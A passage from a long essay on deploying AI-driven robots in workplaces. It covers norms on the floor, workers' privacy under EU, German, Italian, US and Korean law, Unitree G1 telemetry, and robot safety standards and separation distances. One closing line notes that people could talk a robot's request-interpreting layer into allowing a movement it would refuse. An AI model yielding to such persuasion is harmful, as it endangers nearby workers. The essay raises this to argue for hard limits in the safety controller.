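Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo raised a different objection in 2007, calling the theory's reasoning "monological" because one thinker works out what everyone would agree to without asking them. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they argued that legitimacy comes from actual discussion with the people affected. In *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?*, Scherer (2015) still held that the theory had not adequately addressed how to identify and justify hypernorms, but he proposed adding a process of discussion to it. Donaldson (2016) largely accepted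 the criticism in *Donaldsonian Themes*. He admitted that he and Dunfee had neglected discussion and said that the best procedures would include employee voice and public conversation.

A later revision of the theory holds a company only to standards that came out of such discussion and that it has signed. These standards can rule out some conduct, but meeting them doesn't prove that conduct is legitimate, so the company still has to talk to people at each site.

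The revision suits robots better than the original. A reasoning model that decided mid-task whether a crew's norm violated universal morality would be reasoning alone, which is what Scherer and Palazzo objected to. A vendor could instead publish a short list of standards, consult workers about it, and have the robot use it only to reject norms. Meeting the standards wouldn't be enough to make a norm binding.

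### When national law and human rights pull apart

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are a natural starting point for such a list. They refer companies to written standards, namely the main UN human rights instruments and the fundamental labour principles of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, though they aren't a treaty themselves. The ILO added a safe and healthy working environment to its principles in 2022.

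Under Principle 23, which covers conflicts with national law, companies should obey all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever they operate. When requirements conflict, they should look for ways to honour the principles behind those rights. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance, even where local courts are unlikely to act. According to the official commentary, local conditions can make it impossible to respect rights fully. A company should then respect them as far as it can and be able to show what it did.

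The principle doesn't tell companies to break the law. If a country bans independent unions, a deployer could still let workers elect people to speak to management, and set its robots not to record who attends the meetings. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) lists other responses to conflicting laws, including challenging the law in court, delaying compliance, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country. Companies have to make these choices because a robot can't make them in the middle of a shift.

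Custom is a weaker excuse than law. According to the commentary, local context may change the risks but not the responsibility, so a company can't defend an abuse by pointing out that everyone at the site does it. Other principles apply to the vendor as well as the deployer. Under Principle 19, a company should use its leverage when a business partner causes harm, and a vendor that rents out robots and updates their software has plenty. Under Principle 18, companies should consult the people affected directly, allowing for language barriers. If a company can't address every harm at once, Principle 24 gives priority to the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible.

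### Whether a robot's status matters

Donaldson and Dunfee wrote about members of a community, who can object to its norms and leave, but a robot in a workplace hasn't joined the community or agreed to anything.

A robot's not having agreed to a workplace's norms matters less than one might expect, because visitors haven't agreed to them either. In *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, Valentini (2024) says she feels obliged to take off her shoes at a Hindu temple, even if they are new and clean, out of respect for the people who hold to the rule. She argues that people owe some respect to each other's commitments, provided that a commitment is authentic (people wouldn't feel alienated from it on reflection), it is morally permissible, and respecting it isn't too burdensome. This duty is stronger when the commitment is central to someone's identity, but other considerations can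 outweigh it.

The deflationary view, as Valentini calls it, holds that norms matter only because breaking them tends to endanger people, disappoint fair expectations or take advantage of others' cooperation. She objects that someone who borrows an absent camper's pot, cleans it and puts it back has wronged the camper without doing any damage. The two views will usually have the same implications for robots, since a robot that ignores a crew's customs will normally disappoint fair expectations too.

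Neither view requires the robot to have duties. The vendor and the deployer owe the respect, because they put the robot among these people. Bicchieri remarks that it is irrational to resent a malfunctioning computer but reasonable to resent a seller who should have known about the fault. Chad Van Schoelandt argues that resentment is fitting only when people can reasonably expect both sides to recognise the demand behind it as justified. A crew can expect that of a manager, but it is doubtful that they could ever expect it of a robot, so the crew's complaint belongs with the manager.

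Norms of exchange apply differently to a robot because it isn't a colleague. Workers cover each other's breaks and take turns at the worst job because everyone benefits over time. A robot takes no breaks, and the crew may be happy for it to do the worst job every day. Loyalty is similar, since people keep quiet about a workmate's lapse partly because they may need the same favour later, and a robot won't need it.

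A norm should therefore count in N only if the people it affects would endorse it, it is compatible with basic rights, and it still serves a purpose when one of the parties is a machine. The deployer can check most of this by asking workers before the robot arrives, preferably without their manager present.

### Three norms on the floor

Before reaching into a jammed machine, a worker is supposed to cut its power and put a personal padlock on the switch so that nobody can restart it. The crew on one line skips the padlock because a jam takes 40 seconds to clear and the padlock takes three minutes. This is a habit if each worker would skip the padlock anyway to save time, but it has become a norm if the crew mocks anyone who uses one.

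Either way, the robot has no reason to follow the norm. The crew may sincerely approve of it, which could make it authentic in Donaldson and Dunfee's sense, but it exposes people to death or amputation, and safety law in many countries forbids it. The development test doesn't justify it either, because a padlock is cheap in any country. The robot should refuse to restart a machine that someone may be reaching into, and it could bring the padlock over.

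The case is harder when the robot clears the jam itself, because no person's arm is at risk. The robot should still go through the full procedure, even if the line loses three minutes, because workers who see it skip the padlock every day have one more reason to believe that nobody uses padlocks here. That belief helps to sustain the norm of skipping them.

**Filming at prayer.** At another site, several workers pray in a corner of the loading bay. Suppose the law allows filming there, but the workers would find it deeply offensive. The norm against filming them is an ordinary social norm, in that people look away, expect others to do the same, and get angry at anyone who doesn't.

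Here the robot has good reason to comply. The commitment is sincere, harms nobody and is central to these people's lives, so it carries a lot of weight on Valentini's account. Respecting it is easy, since the robot can take another route or wait ten minutes. Donaldson and Dunfee's first priority rule also supports complying, because the matter concerns one community and harms nobody outside it.

The norm still counts even if most of the staff don't pray. A majority test applied to the whole site could overlook it, but the workers who pray are a community too, and they are the ones the camera would offend. Other reasons can still outweigh the norm. For example, if someone collapses during prayers, the robot should go and look.

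On a third site, workers don't report cuts, bruises or minor burns. Nobody announced this rule. It may have started with a bonus for accident-free months, or with a worker who reported a burn and then lost shifts.

The norm against reporting minor injuries looks weak on authenticity, because people can't easily object to a rule that nobody admits exists, and each worker may privately wish that the others would report. Bicchieri would still call it a norm, since people act on what they think others expect. Valentini requires that people actually believe in the rule, so if nobody does, she would call it an illusion of a norm, with no commitments behind it to respect. The norm also hides danger, because five small cuts at one machine may be the only warning before a serious injury. The duty not to inform on a workmate is a norm of exchange, which gives the robot no reason to stay silent.

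The robot shouldn't automatically name every injured worker, though. A worker with a cut thumb has a fair interest in deciding who hears about it, particularly if they could lose shifts over a report, and that interest doesn't depend on the norm. By default, the robot should report the hazard without the name, for example "sharp edge at station four, two cuts this week". On a small crew that may still identify someone, so the deployer should agree on the details with the workers first. Where the law requires the employer to record an injury, the robot must not help to hide it, for example by deleting footage on a supervisor's orders. If an injury is serious, the robot should call for help at once.

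The deployer could also post the number of anonymous reports each month. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may collapse quickly once people learn how many others are breaking them. A worker who sees a count of eleven on the noticeboard has some evidence that the rest of the crew also dislikes the silence.

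## Cameras, microphones and workers' privacy

A robot must be able to detect the people on site before it can go around those at prayer, or report a sharp edge without naming the worker it cut. A mobile robot has to measure how far away each person is and estimate where they will step next, many times a second. If it takes spoken orders, its microphone usually has to be on before anyone speaks to it. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) lists a depth camera, microphones, a laser scanner and a satellite positioning receiver on the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree.

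Suppose a robot's camera senses a worker standing in an aisle, and the robot slows down. The robot may also store the image in a log and send the log to its vendor, whose engineers want to know why it slowed. A manager may later use the image to judge the worker, for example by asking why they weren't at their bench. Laws treat sensing, storing, sending and judging differently. The robot needs only the sensing to avoid a collision, and a second later it no longer needs the image for that.

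### Privacy as contextual integrity

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Each social context, such as a clinic, a school or a workplace, has norms about who may pass on what to whom. A flow that follows these norms has what Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, and a flow that breaks them violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. By this definition, a robot's camera can violate the privacy of warehouse workers even though they can see and hear each other all day.

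Five parameters describe a flow of information: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms under which the information flows). Suppose a packer tells a workmate that her back hurts while a robot is passing with its microphone on.

| Parameter | The conversation | The robot's log | A copy for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
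| Subject | The packer | The packer | The packer |
| Sender | The packer | The deployer, through its robot | The deployer's technical staff |
| Recipient | A workmate | The vendor's engineers | The person who sets her shifts |
| Information | Her back pain | Her back pain | Her back pain |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | Automatic upload, under a contract she hasn't seen | On request, without her knowledge |

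Each new flow breaks the norm under which she spoke, even though the subject and the information stay the same. If the robot only works out which direction a voice came from and then overwrites the sound, nobody new learns about her back. But deleting the sound doesn't help if the reasoning model has already written "packer at bench two has back pain" into its notes for later tasks.

Critics object that this approach favours existing customs, since any new technology changes some flow of information. Nissenbaum argues that a departure from the norms creates a presumption against the new flow, which people can rebut by showing that the new flow serves the context's purposes better. A robot that calls for help when someone collapses could pass that test. The theory is less useful when managers and workers disagree about their workplace's norms. Some countries' laws deal with such disagreements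 by requiring the two sides to negotiate before employers install the equipment.

### European data protection law

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to all four acts. Its definition of processing includes collection, so a robot that films an identifiable worker processes personal data even if it stores nothing. The deployer must specify its purposes, collect only the data they require, tell people about the collection, and not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. For example, it can't collect footage to investigate collisions and then use it to track workers' hours.

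The deployer also needs a legal basis for processing workers' personal data. Consent is a weak basis at work because employees who fear losing their jobs can't refuse freely. In IG Metall's *We must rule out performance and behavioral monitoring* (2022), Holger Schott, a works council member at the vehicle-parts maker ZF WABCO, explains that this usually leaves legitimate interest. He says this leads to disputes because "everyone believes they have such an interest". His council's agreement with the company prohibits processing personal data unless both sides have agreed an exception. Schott says discussing each exception often shows that the work can be done without the data.

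A legal obligation can also justify processing, but only if it comes from EU or member state law. A vendor's specification doesn't qualify, and neither does an American statute that requires a log.

Article 88 of the GDPR (reproduced in Advisera's *Full Text of EU GDPR*) lets member states set more specific rules for employees' data by law or collective agreement, so the rules can differ between two plants in the EU. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in December 2024 that these collective agreements must still meet the GDPR's general principles, so workers' representatives can't waive them.

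Further rules apply when data leaves the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Companies usually rely on either a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately or standard contract clauses between sender and recipient. European regulators generally count remote access by another company as a transfer, so the rules can apply to a log stored on a German server if the vendor's engineer opens it from California. They can also apply to a live view for a remote operator outside the EEA.

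The EU's AI Act bans using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and posture, and the safety exception as covering protection of life and health, not property. The Act's preamble distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a robot may warn that a forklift driver is falling asleep but not report that a packer looks bored. A general-purpose reasoning model might add the remark about boredom when a manager asks what is happening at station four, so the vendor needs to test for this.

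### Agreement before installation in Germany and Italy

Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives a works council a right of co-determination when an employer brings in or operates technical equipment "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the law firm Luther's translation. The employer therefore needs the council's agreement before switching the equipment on. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and an independent chair votes only if they tie, according to the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation of the Act.

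The Federal Labour Court reads the word "designed" broadly. GÖRG's *IT co-determination updates* explains that a device counts if it is objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A camera meant for steering can therefore fall under the rule. The Federal Administrative Court, which handles the equivalent rule for public employees, has asked whether the device creates actual "monitoring pressure", so a robot could need an agreement in a private warehouse but not in a city depot. Luther complains that the broad reading encourages some works councils to obstruct new technology for its own sake. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) advises employers to expect to comply with section 87 and with the council's general right to information in AI projects, though not every tool triggers every right.

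Two German cases resemble a robot's situation. In the first, a company gave branch staff headsets for talking to each other. Staff took one at random each day, and nobody noted who had which. SHRM's *Germany headset system monitoring subject to co-determination* reports that the works council's rights applied even though the system did not record or save conversations.

In the other case, a company used cameras during the COVID-19 pandemic to check that workers kept a safe distance from each other. It sent the images abroad, where they were anonymised. According to IOE's *Germany labour court decision on video surveillance for distance monitoring during COVID-19*, the court found that the company had violated the works council's co-determination rights, and that the transfer broke its agreement with the council. The cameras' safety purpose did not excuse the company from involving the council.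 A vendor that promises to blur faces once footage reaches its servers could meet the same objection. Blurring them on the robot would avoid sending the faces.

Article 4 of Italy's 1970 Workers' Statute, rewritten in 2015, also covers equipment that merely makes remote monitoring of workers possible. An employer may use it only for organisational or production needs, workplace safety, or the protection of company property. The employer must first reach an agreement with union representatives. Without one, it needs authorisation from the labour inspectorate, a public authority. In Germany, a disagreement goes to a committee with members from both sides.

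The Italian rule exempts tools that workers use to do their jobs. A robot arm that a worker guides by hand might qualify, but a robot that carries parts past twenty workers probably wouldn't, because most of them don't use it. Employers may use lawfully collected information to manage employees, including to discipline them, but only if they have told workers how the equipment and the checks work and have complied with data protection law.

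Neighbouring countries set different limits. The Liechtenstein National Administration's *Monitoring of the employees* states that employers may not use systems designed to monitor workers' behaviour. Systems needed for other reasons must not harm employees' health or freedom of movement.

### Recording laws in the United States and South Korea

Under the US federal Wiretap Act, a private person may record a conversation if one party consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. California's Penal Code requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. If a worker reports a fault to the robot in private, and the deployer counts as the other party, the federal rule allows the deployer to record the conversation, but California's rule also requires the worker's consent.

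The contrast matters less when the robot overhears two workers talking. Neither the robot nor the deployer is a party to that conversation, so recording it can break federal law too if neither worker consents. Both statutes protect only conversations that people reasonably expect to be private. A conversation shouted across a loading bay may not qualify, and clear notices that a robot records sound can weaken that expectation.

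Both statutes can also apply when a robot listens without storing anything. California's covers eavesdropping with an amplifying or recording device, and the federal one covers using a device to acquire the contents of speech. A detector that recognises breaking glass does not acquire such contents, but a model that transcribes nearby speech to check whether anyone is addressing the robot arguably does, even if it deletes the transcript immediately.

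Illinois has a separate law for biometric identifiers, including voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting them, a company must explain its purpose in writing and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. An employer may make the release a condition of employment, although consent obtained that way would be unlikely to count as freely given under the GDPR. The Illinois law would apply to a robot that scans employees' faces to greet them by name, but should not apply to one that detects "a person" without measuring the face.

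The US National Labor Relations Act bars employers from interfering with workers who organise, and the board that enforces it has long treated out-of-the-ordinary surveillance of union activity as interference. A manager may notice a union meeting held openly in the car park, but sending a robot to loiter beside it would be hard to defend. A robot that passes on its normal route resembles a security camera that was already there. The deployer could still break the law by searching the robot's old footage to find out who attended, which bears on the organiser case.

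Since September 2023, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has had specific rules for cameras that are worn, carried or mounted on movable objects. A business filming people in public places has to signal that it is filming, for example with a light, a sound or a sign. A robot restocking an open shop would fall under this rule. In a closed factory, the Act's general rules apply, and a separate statute makes installing worker surveillance equipment a matter for consultation with the labour-management council. This gives workers less power than German co-determination does. Korean law also prohibits recording other people's private conversations or listening to them with a device.

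The laws discussed here differ on filming signals, but none would prevent a vendor from fitting every robot with a light that shows when the camera is storing images.

### The fine on Amazon's French warehouses

A dispute in France shows how European regulators and courts assess idle-time logs. In late December 2023 France's privacy regulator, CNIL, imposed a €32 million fine on Amazon France Logistique, mainly over the handheld scanners in its warehouses. Each scan fed indicators of a worker's productivity, inactivity and quality of work, according to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024). CNIL found three of these indicators unlawful. One flagged an item that a worker stored less than 1.25 seconds after scanning the previous one. Another flagged scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more, and the third covered interruptions of one to ten minutes.

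CNIL accepted that the business needed precise, real-time information, but objected that workers might have to justify any pause, however short. It also found that real-time data and weekly totals were enough for supervisors to reassign, assess and train people, so they didn't need every detail from the previous 31 days. The fine also covered security cameras. Amazon had not properly informed staff or visitors about them, and several people accessed the camera software through one shared account with a weak password.

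Amazon appealed (Reuters, *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*, 2024). On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court held all three indicators lawful. It found the idle-time indicator proportionate because it appeared only after more than ten minutes of inactivity during certain tasks and didn't apply to legally required breaks. It read the shorter indicator as covering only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. The court upheld the finding on storage because Amazon hadn't shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days.

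The ruling therefore allows more monitoring than the original decision suggested, and articles that cite only the €32 million fine overstate how strict the law is. But the ruling doesn't allow all monitoring. Amazon's indicator came from a tool that workers were already using, and it ignored short pauses. A robot that logs every idle minute by camera differs on both points. CNIL also still enforces the rules on ordinary cameras. Its *Sanctions and corrective measures* counts 16 organisations that it sanctioned in 2025 over video surveillance of employees.

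### What the Unitree G1 sends home

A deployer can comply with these laws only if it knows what data the robot sends out. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took a G1 apart and captured its outgoing messages just before the robot encrypted them. During a ten-minute capture on 9 September 2025, the robot sent a status message of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes. The messages contained battery readings, the robot's tilt and heading, the position and temperature of its joints, a list of running services and the load on its computer. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice to users and no way to opt out. If someone stopped the reporting software, another program restarted it.

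Other software on the G1 continuously published sound, video and laser maps on the robot's internal network, and the robot also had software that could stream video to a cloud service. The study's summary says that audio and visual data went to external servers, but the captured messages don't show this. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge in their shorter paper that they couldn't confirm that these channels were used for surveillance.

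The volume of data is also evidence against live video. The robot sent 187,378 bytes to its main server in the ten minutes, or about 2,500 bits per second. Compressed speech normally needs at least twice that rate, and video far more. But the study also reports a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the same connection, roughly 400 times higher, and does not explain the difference.

Text takes much less space. Speech at 150 words a minute comes to about 900 bytes of text a minute, so 187,378 bytes could hold a transcript of more than three hours of speech. Nothing in the capture shows that the robot sent a transcript, but the shorter paper describes a separate connection, used by the robot's chat service, that could carry them.

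Unitree replied that its robots are offline by default. Once a customer connects one, it may send basic information such as its serial number and health status to servers in Singapore or the customer's country, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). The studies had described the servers as Chinese. Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot security company, and his study recommends the kind of security software the company develops, so he has a commercial interest in the findings. No independent audit has settled the dispute, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*. Mayoral-Vilches's study is good evidence that one G1 sent status data without notifying its user, but weak evidence that G1s send video and audio to Unitree.

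Status data can still reveal information about workers. CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots* points out that joint and movement records, collected for long enough, show routines and the layout of a building. If a robot waits at a bench until the packer is ready, its movement log also records how long the packer took.

CIIRC, an institute at the Czech Technical University, recommends putting the robot on an isolated network that blocks any traffic the deployer hasn't approved, and running AI models on a local computer. Keeping the robot fully offline gives more protection but means losing updates and remote support. Modifying the robot's software can void the warranty, but network controls let a deployer stop an unlawful data transfer without rewriting the vendor's rules inside the robot.

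### The recording case at three sites

In the recording case, the robot's microphone stays on throughout the shift. The table compares two ways to handle the sound: keeping it, or processing it on the robot and discarding it within seconds.

| Site | Robot keeps the sound | Robot processes and discards it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Recording private speech without authority is a crime. The works council must also agree to the system. | The works council probably still has to agree, and workers must still be told. |
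| Italy | The deployer needs a permitted purpose, plus a union agreement or the inspectorate's authorisation. | The same procedure applies if the microphone makes monitoring possible. |
| California | Everyone in a confidential conversation must consent. | Detecting sounds is low-risk. Transcribing other people's talk may still count as eavesdropping. |

Discarding the sound removes most of the differences over storage and transfer, because it leaves no file for the deployer to secure, a manager to search or the vendor to export. Deployers in Germany and Italy must still negotiate, because that duty depends on what the equipment can do. The case for co-determination is weaker than it was for the headsets if no one can ever hear what the robot picks up, but a software update could change that, so the deployer would be wise to cover updates in the agreement too.

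The vendor can go further by having a small program listen for the robot's name and pass sound to the reasoning model only after hearing it. Or workers could press a button to talk. Either option would reduce the risk under California law, and the button would let the microphone stay off for most of the shift.

A robot can often comply with both a logging duty and a ban on audio recording. The EU's new machinery regulation will require some autonomous machines to record data about the safety decisions their software makes, and to keep it for a year. An entry such as "14:02:07, person at 0.6 metres, stopped" contains no speech and would probably satisfy the rule. If the robot stopped because it detected a scream, it could log the type of sound, its direction and the software's confidence score.

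A true conflict arises if the specification requires the sound itself. Suppose the robot must preserve the 30 seconds of sound before any collision. It can't predict collisions, so it has to hold the last 30 seconds in memory all day, which a German court might already regard as recording. When it hits someone, it must keep the sound to meet the specification and delete it to obey the ban. No action satisfies both, so V ∩ L is empty. Encrypting the file would limit who can hear it, but the robot would still have made an illegal recording. The people nearby could consent, but the injured worker may be unable to.

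Local laws can conflict with each other in the same way. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence. If a robot in California unlawfully records a confidential conversation just before an accident, keeping the file prolongs that violation, but deleting it may violate the duty to preserve evidence. The deployer can avoid both problems by switching off the rolling buffer before the shift, if the vendor allows it. The later comparison covers how each of the three designs handles a robot that arrives with the buffer on.

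### The idle-time case at three sites

The manager in the idle-time case wants the robot to log each worker's idle minutes. The robot would then be judging whether workers are idle as well as sensing and storing data, so deleting the images doesn't solve the problem. It could delete every frame and still keep "station four, idle, 10:15 to 10:21". Leaving out names makes little difference, because the shift rota shows who was at station four.

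At the German site, the log counts as monitoring under any reading of section 87, so the manager can't order it without the works council's agreement. Even an agreement might not be enough, because the Works Constitution Act requires both the employer and the works council to protect employees' personality rights. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down a conciliation award that allowed an insurer to track its claims staff's work continuously. An agreement that limits the log to weekly totals for a whole line would have a better chance of being upheld.

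At the Italian site, checking whether individuals are idle isn't a permitted purpose. The manager might call it a production need, and the unions or the inspectorate would then have to decide whether that description is honest. If they agreed to the camera only for navigation, the robot should refuse to keep the log.

The Californian manager has much more freedom. A silent log records no conversation, so the consent rule doesn't apply. The state's privacy law requires larger businesses to tell employees what they collect and why, and federal law forbids using the log to target organisers. The order is probably lawful within those limits. But no law requires the log, so a vendor whose specification prohibits individual monitoring can have the robot decline at all three sites without breaking local law.

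The vendor also has a practical reason to do so, because the log would often be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot passes each station every six minutes, or 80 times in an eight-hour shift, and logs six idle minutes whenever it sees a worker standing still on two passes in a row. A worker who pauses for a few seconds at a time, adding up to 10% of the shift, has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of being seen standing still on both passes in any given pair, if the pauses are independent. With 79 pairs in a shift, the robot would record about 0.8 false idle periods a day, or four in a five-day week. A manager who disciplined the worker over those four entries would be punishing them for short pauses that happened to coincide with the robot's passes. A scanner that runs continuously doesn't make this mistake, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

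## Physical safety, pace of work and workers' say over robots

A robot that moves among people can injure them as well as record them. Some safety rules are laws, which inspectors and courts enforce. Others are voluntary technical standards, which engineers, manufacturers and regulators write together. Standards still matter because laws refer to them, customers write them into contracts, and courts treat them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

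### The standard for industrial robots

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Reichwein (2026), in *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*, describes the standard's February 2025 revision as its first major overhaul in fourteen years. Part 1 covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer. Part 2 covers the application, meaning the robot, its tool, the object it handles, the site layout and the people nearby. The revision dropped the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be safe or unsafe to share a space with. For example, an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper is dangerous when it swings a sheet of steel at neck height.

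Under Part 2, the integrator (the company that fits the robot into the workplace) lists the application's hazards, estimates how likely and severe injuries would be, chooses protective measures and tests them. If there is no fence, the integrator has two main options. Speed and separation monitoring makes the robot slow down or stop before anyone can touch it. Power and force limiting allows contact but caps how hard the robot can press. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that the revision mostly absorbed, set the cap at 140 newtons (about the weight of 14 kilograms) for a trapped hand and 65 newtons for the face.

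This procedure assumes that somebody knows the application in advance, but a supervisor can give a general-purpose robot a new one in a sentence. Reichwein argues that a model can be moved to a new body within hours, but the evidence that the robot is safe does not carry over, because a different hand changes the grip force and the places where fingers can get caught. He may gain from this argument because he runs an engineering company with its own patent filings, but it follows from how the standard works. An integrator can partly address the problem by assessing a family of tasks in the worst case, with the heaviest load, the sharpest part and the highest speed. The robot should then decline any task outside that family, even if a manager asks for it and no law or specification forbids it.

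### Robots that have to balance

ISO 10218 is written for robots that stay upright without actively balancing. Most other robot standards are too, as the engineering association IEEE (2025) noted in a report on humanoids. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means committee members are commenting on the text. A wider vote, final approval and publication come later. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a robot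 parts supplier that belongs to the working group. Publication is therefore likely around mid-2028.

The finished standard will still leave gaps. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves the integration of applications to a second part of the standard. Shops and other public places come under a different standard, whose revision is in the approval phase, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. A humanoid that unloads pallets in a closed stockroom and then restocks the shop next door could fall under both standards.

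### What the law requires

The EU's machinery regulation, which is legally binding from 20 January 2027, specifies what a machine must achieve and largely lets the manufacturer choose how. If the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal), authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to prove compliance another way. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that Germany's standards body plans to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European and German standard, so following it could eventually give manufacturers this presumption. The regulation also requires an outside body to check safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

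EU law has no separate category for humanoids, and the AI Act's requirements depend on what a robot does, as the law firm SKW Schwarz explains in *Physical AI and Humanoid Robots as a New Regulatory Reality* (2026). The Act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks based on workers' individual behaviour and evaluating their performance. High-risk systems need risk management, logs and human oversight, and employers must tell workers and their representatives before using one. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

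The United States has no federal safety regulation specifically for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies its general rules on machinery and the "general duty clause" of a 1970 statute, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation of the clause, OSHA must show that such a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, and that a feasible remedy was available. The robot safety standard ISO 10218, which the United States adopted in 2025 as ANSI/A3 R15.06, can help OSHA prove both recognition and a feasible remedy, although ignoring the standard isn't an offence in itself.

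South Korean employers must generally put a fence at least 1.8 metres high around a working robot, or use devices such as pressure mats and light curtains where a fence won't fit. The labour minister can lift this requirement for a robot that meets Korean or international safety standards, so whether the law requires a fence can depend on a voluntary standard. A humanoid that walks between workbenches can't do its job behind a fence, so its deployer needs the exemption, but there is not yet an international standard for balancing robots. Company executives can go to prison for a year or more if someone dies because they neglected their safety duties.

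China is still writing most of its humanoid rules. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed creating at least 100 key standards by 2028, covering testing, safety, ethical requirements and identification codes for individual robots (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (李, 2026) reports that China also plans a standard on the ethical design of humanoids. Chinese national standards can be mandatory (marked GB) or recommended (GB/T), so a deployer has to check the label before treating one as law.

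| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Voluntary standard | A customer, if its contract requires compliance |
| ISO 25785-1 | Unfinished draft | Nobody yet |
| EU machinery regulation | Law, applying from 20 January 2027 | National product safety authorities |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | Law, postponed | National authorities, from December 2027 |
| US general duty clause | Law | OSHA |
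| South Korea's fence rule | Law | Labour inspectors |
| China's humanoid programme | Draft guideline | Nobody yet |

### How far away a robot must stop

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to be still by the time a person could reach it. ISO/TS 15066 gave a formula for the distance at which it must react. In simplified form:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + B + C + Z

S is the protective separation distance. The person approaches at speed v_h, which designers usually take to be 1.6 metres per second. The robot moves at speed v_r, takes t_r to react and then t_s to brake, and travels distance B while braking. C allows for how far someone can reach towards the robot before the sensor detects them, and Z allows for measurement error.

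Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. In that half second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres. The robot travels 0.1 metres before it brakes and 0.2 metres while braking. Another 0.2 metres for reach and measurement error brings the total to 1.3 metres.

A slower robot needs less room because it stops sooner, which gives the person less time to approach. The table assumes the same braking force at each speed.

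| Robot's speed | Person's walk | Robot's travel before braking | Braking | Reach and error | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 1.30 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.48 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.20 m | 0.78 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m | 0.20 m | 0.56 m |

These distances depend on assumptions about speed and reach. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in the half second, which raises the first total to 2 metres. The allowance for reach is also low, because a scanner near the floor detects legs but not an outstretched arm. Designers commonly allow at least 0.85 metres for that, which would bring the first total to about 2 metres even at walking pace.

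In the separation case, suppose the set distance is 1.3 metres and the robot's route runs 0.9 metres from a packer's bench, so the robot stops every time it passes. Stopping satisfies the specification and the law, and the crew's habit of stepping close doesn't require the robot to keep moving, so this is a compatible difference. But if the robot passes 60 times a shift and waits 20 seconds each time, it loses 20 minutes.

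The robot shouldn't learn from the crew to keep a shorter distance. A hundred close passes without an injury are weak evidence that 0.9 metres is safe at full speed, because the robot stopped every time. Slowing the robot to 0.5 metres per second along the 4 metres beside the bench is a better solution. It then needs only 0.78 metres, so it can pass the packer without stopping. The slower stretch adds 4 seconds a pass, or 4 minutes a shift. The vendor has to allow a distance that varies with speed, and the integrator has to test it. If the vendor refuses, the deployer can move the bench or the route.

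The final limit belongs in the safety controller, whoever makes the change, because, as Reichwein argues, people could persuade a layer that interprets requests to allow a movement it would otherwise refuse.

### Why cutting power can be dangerous

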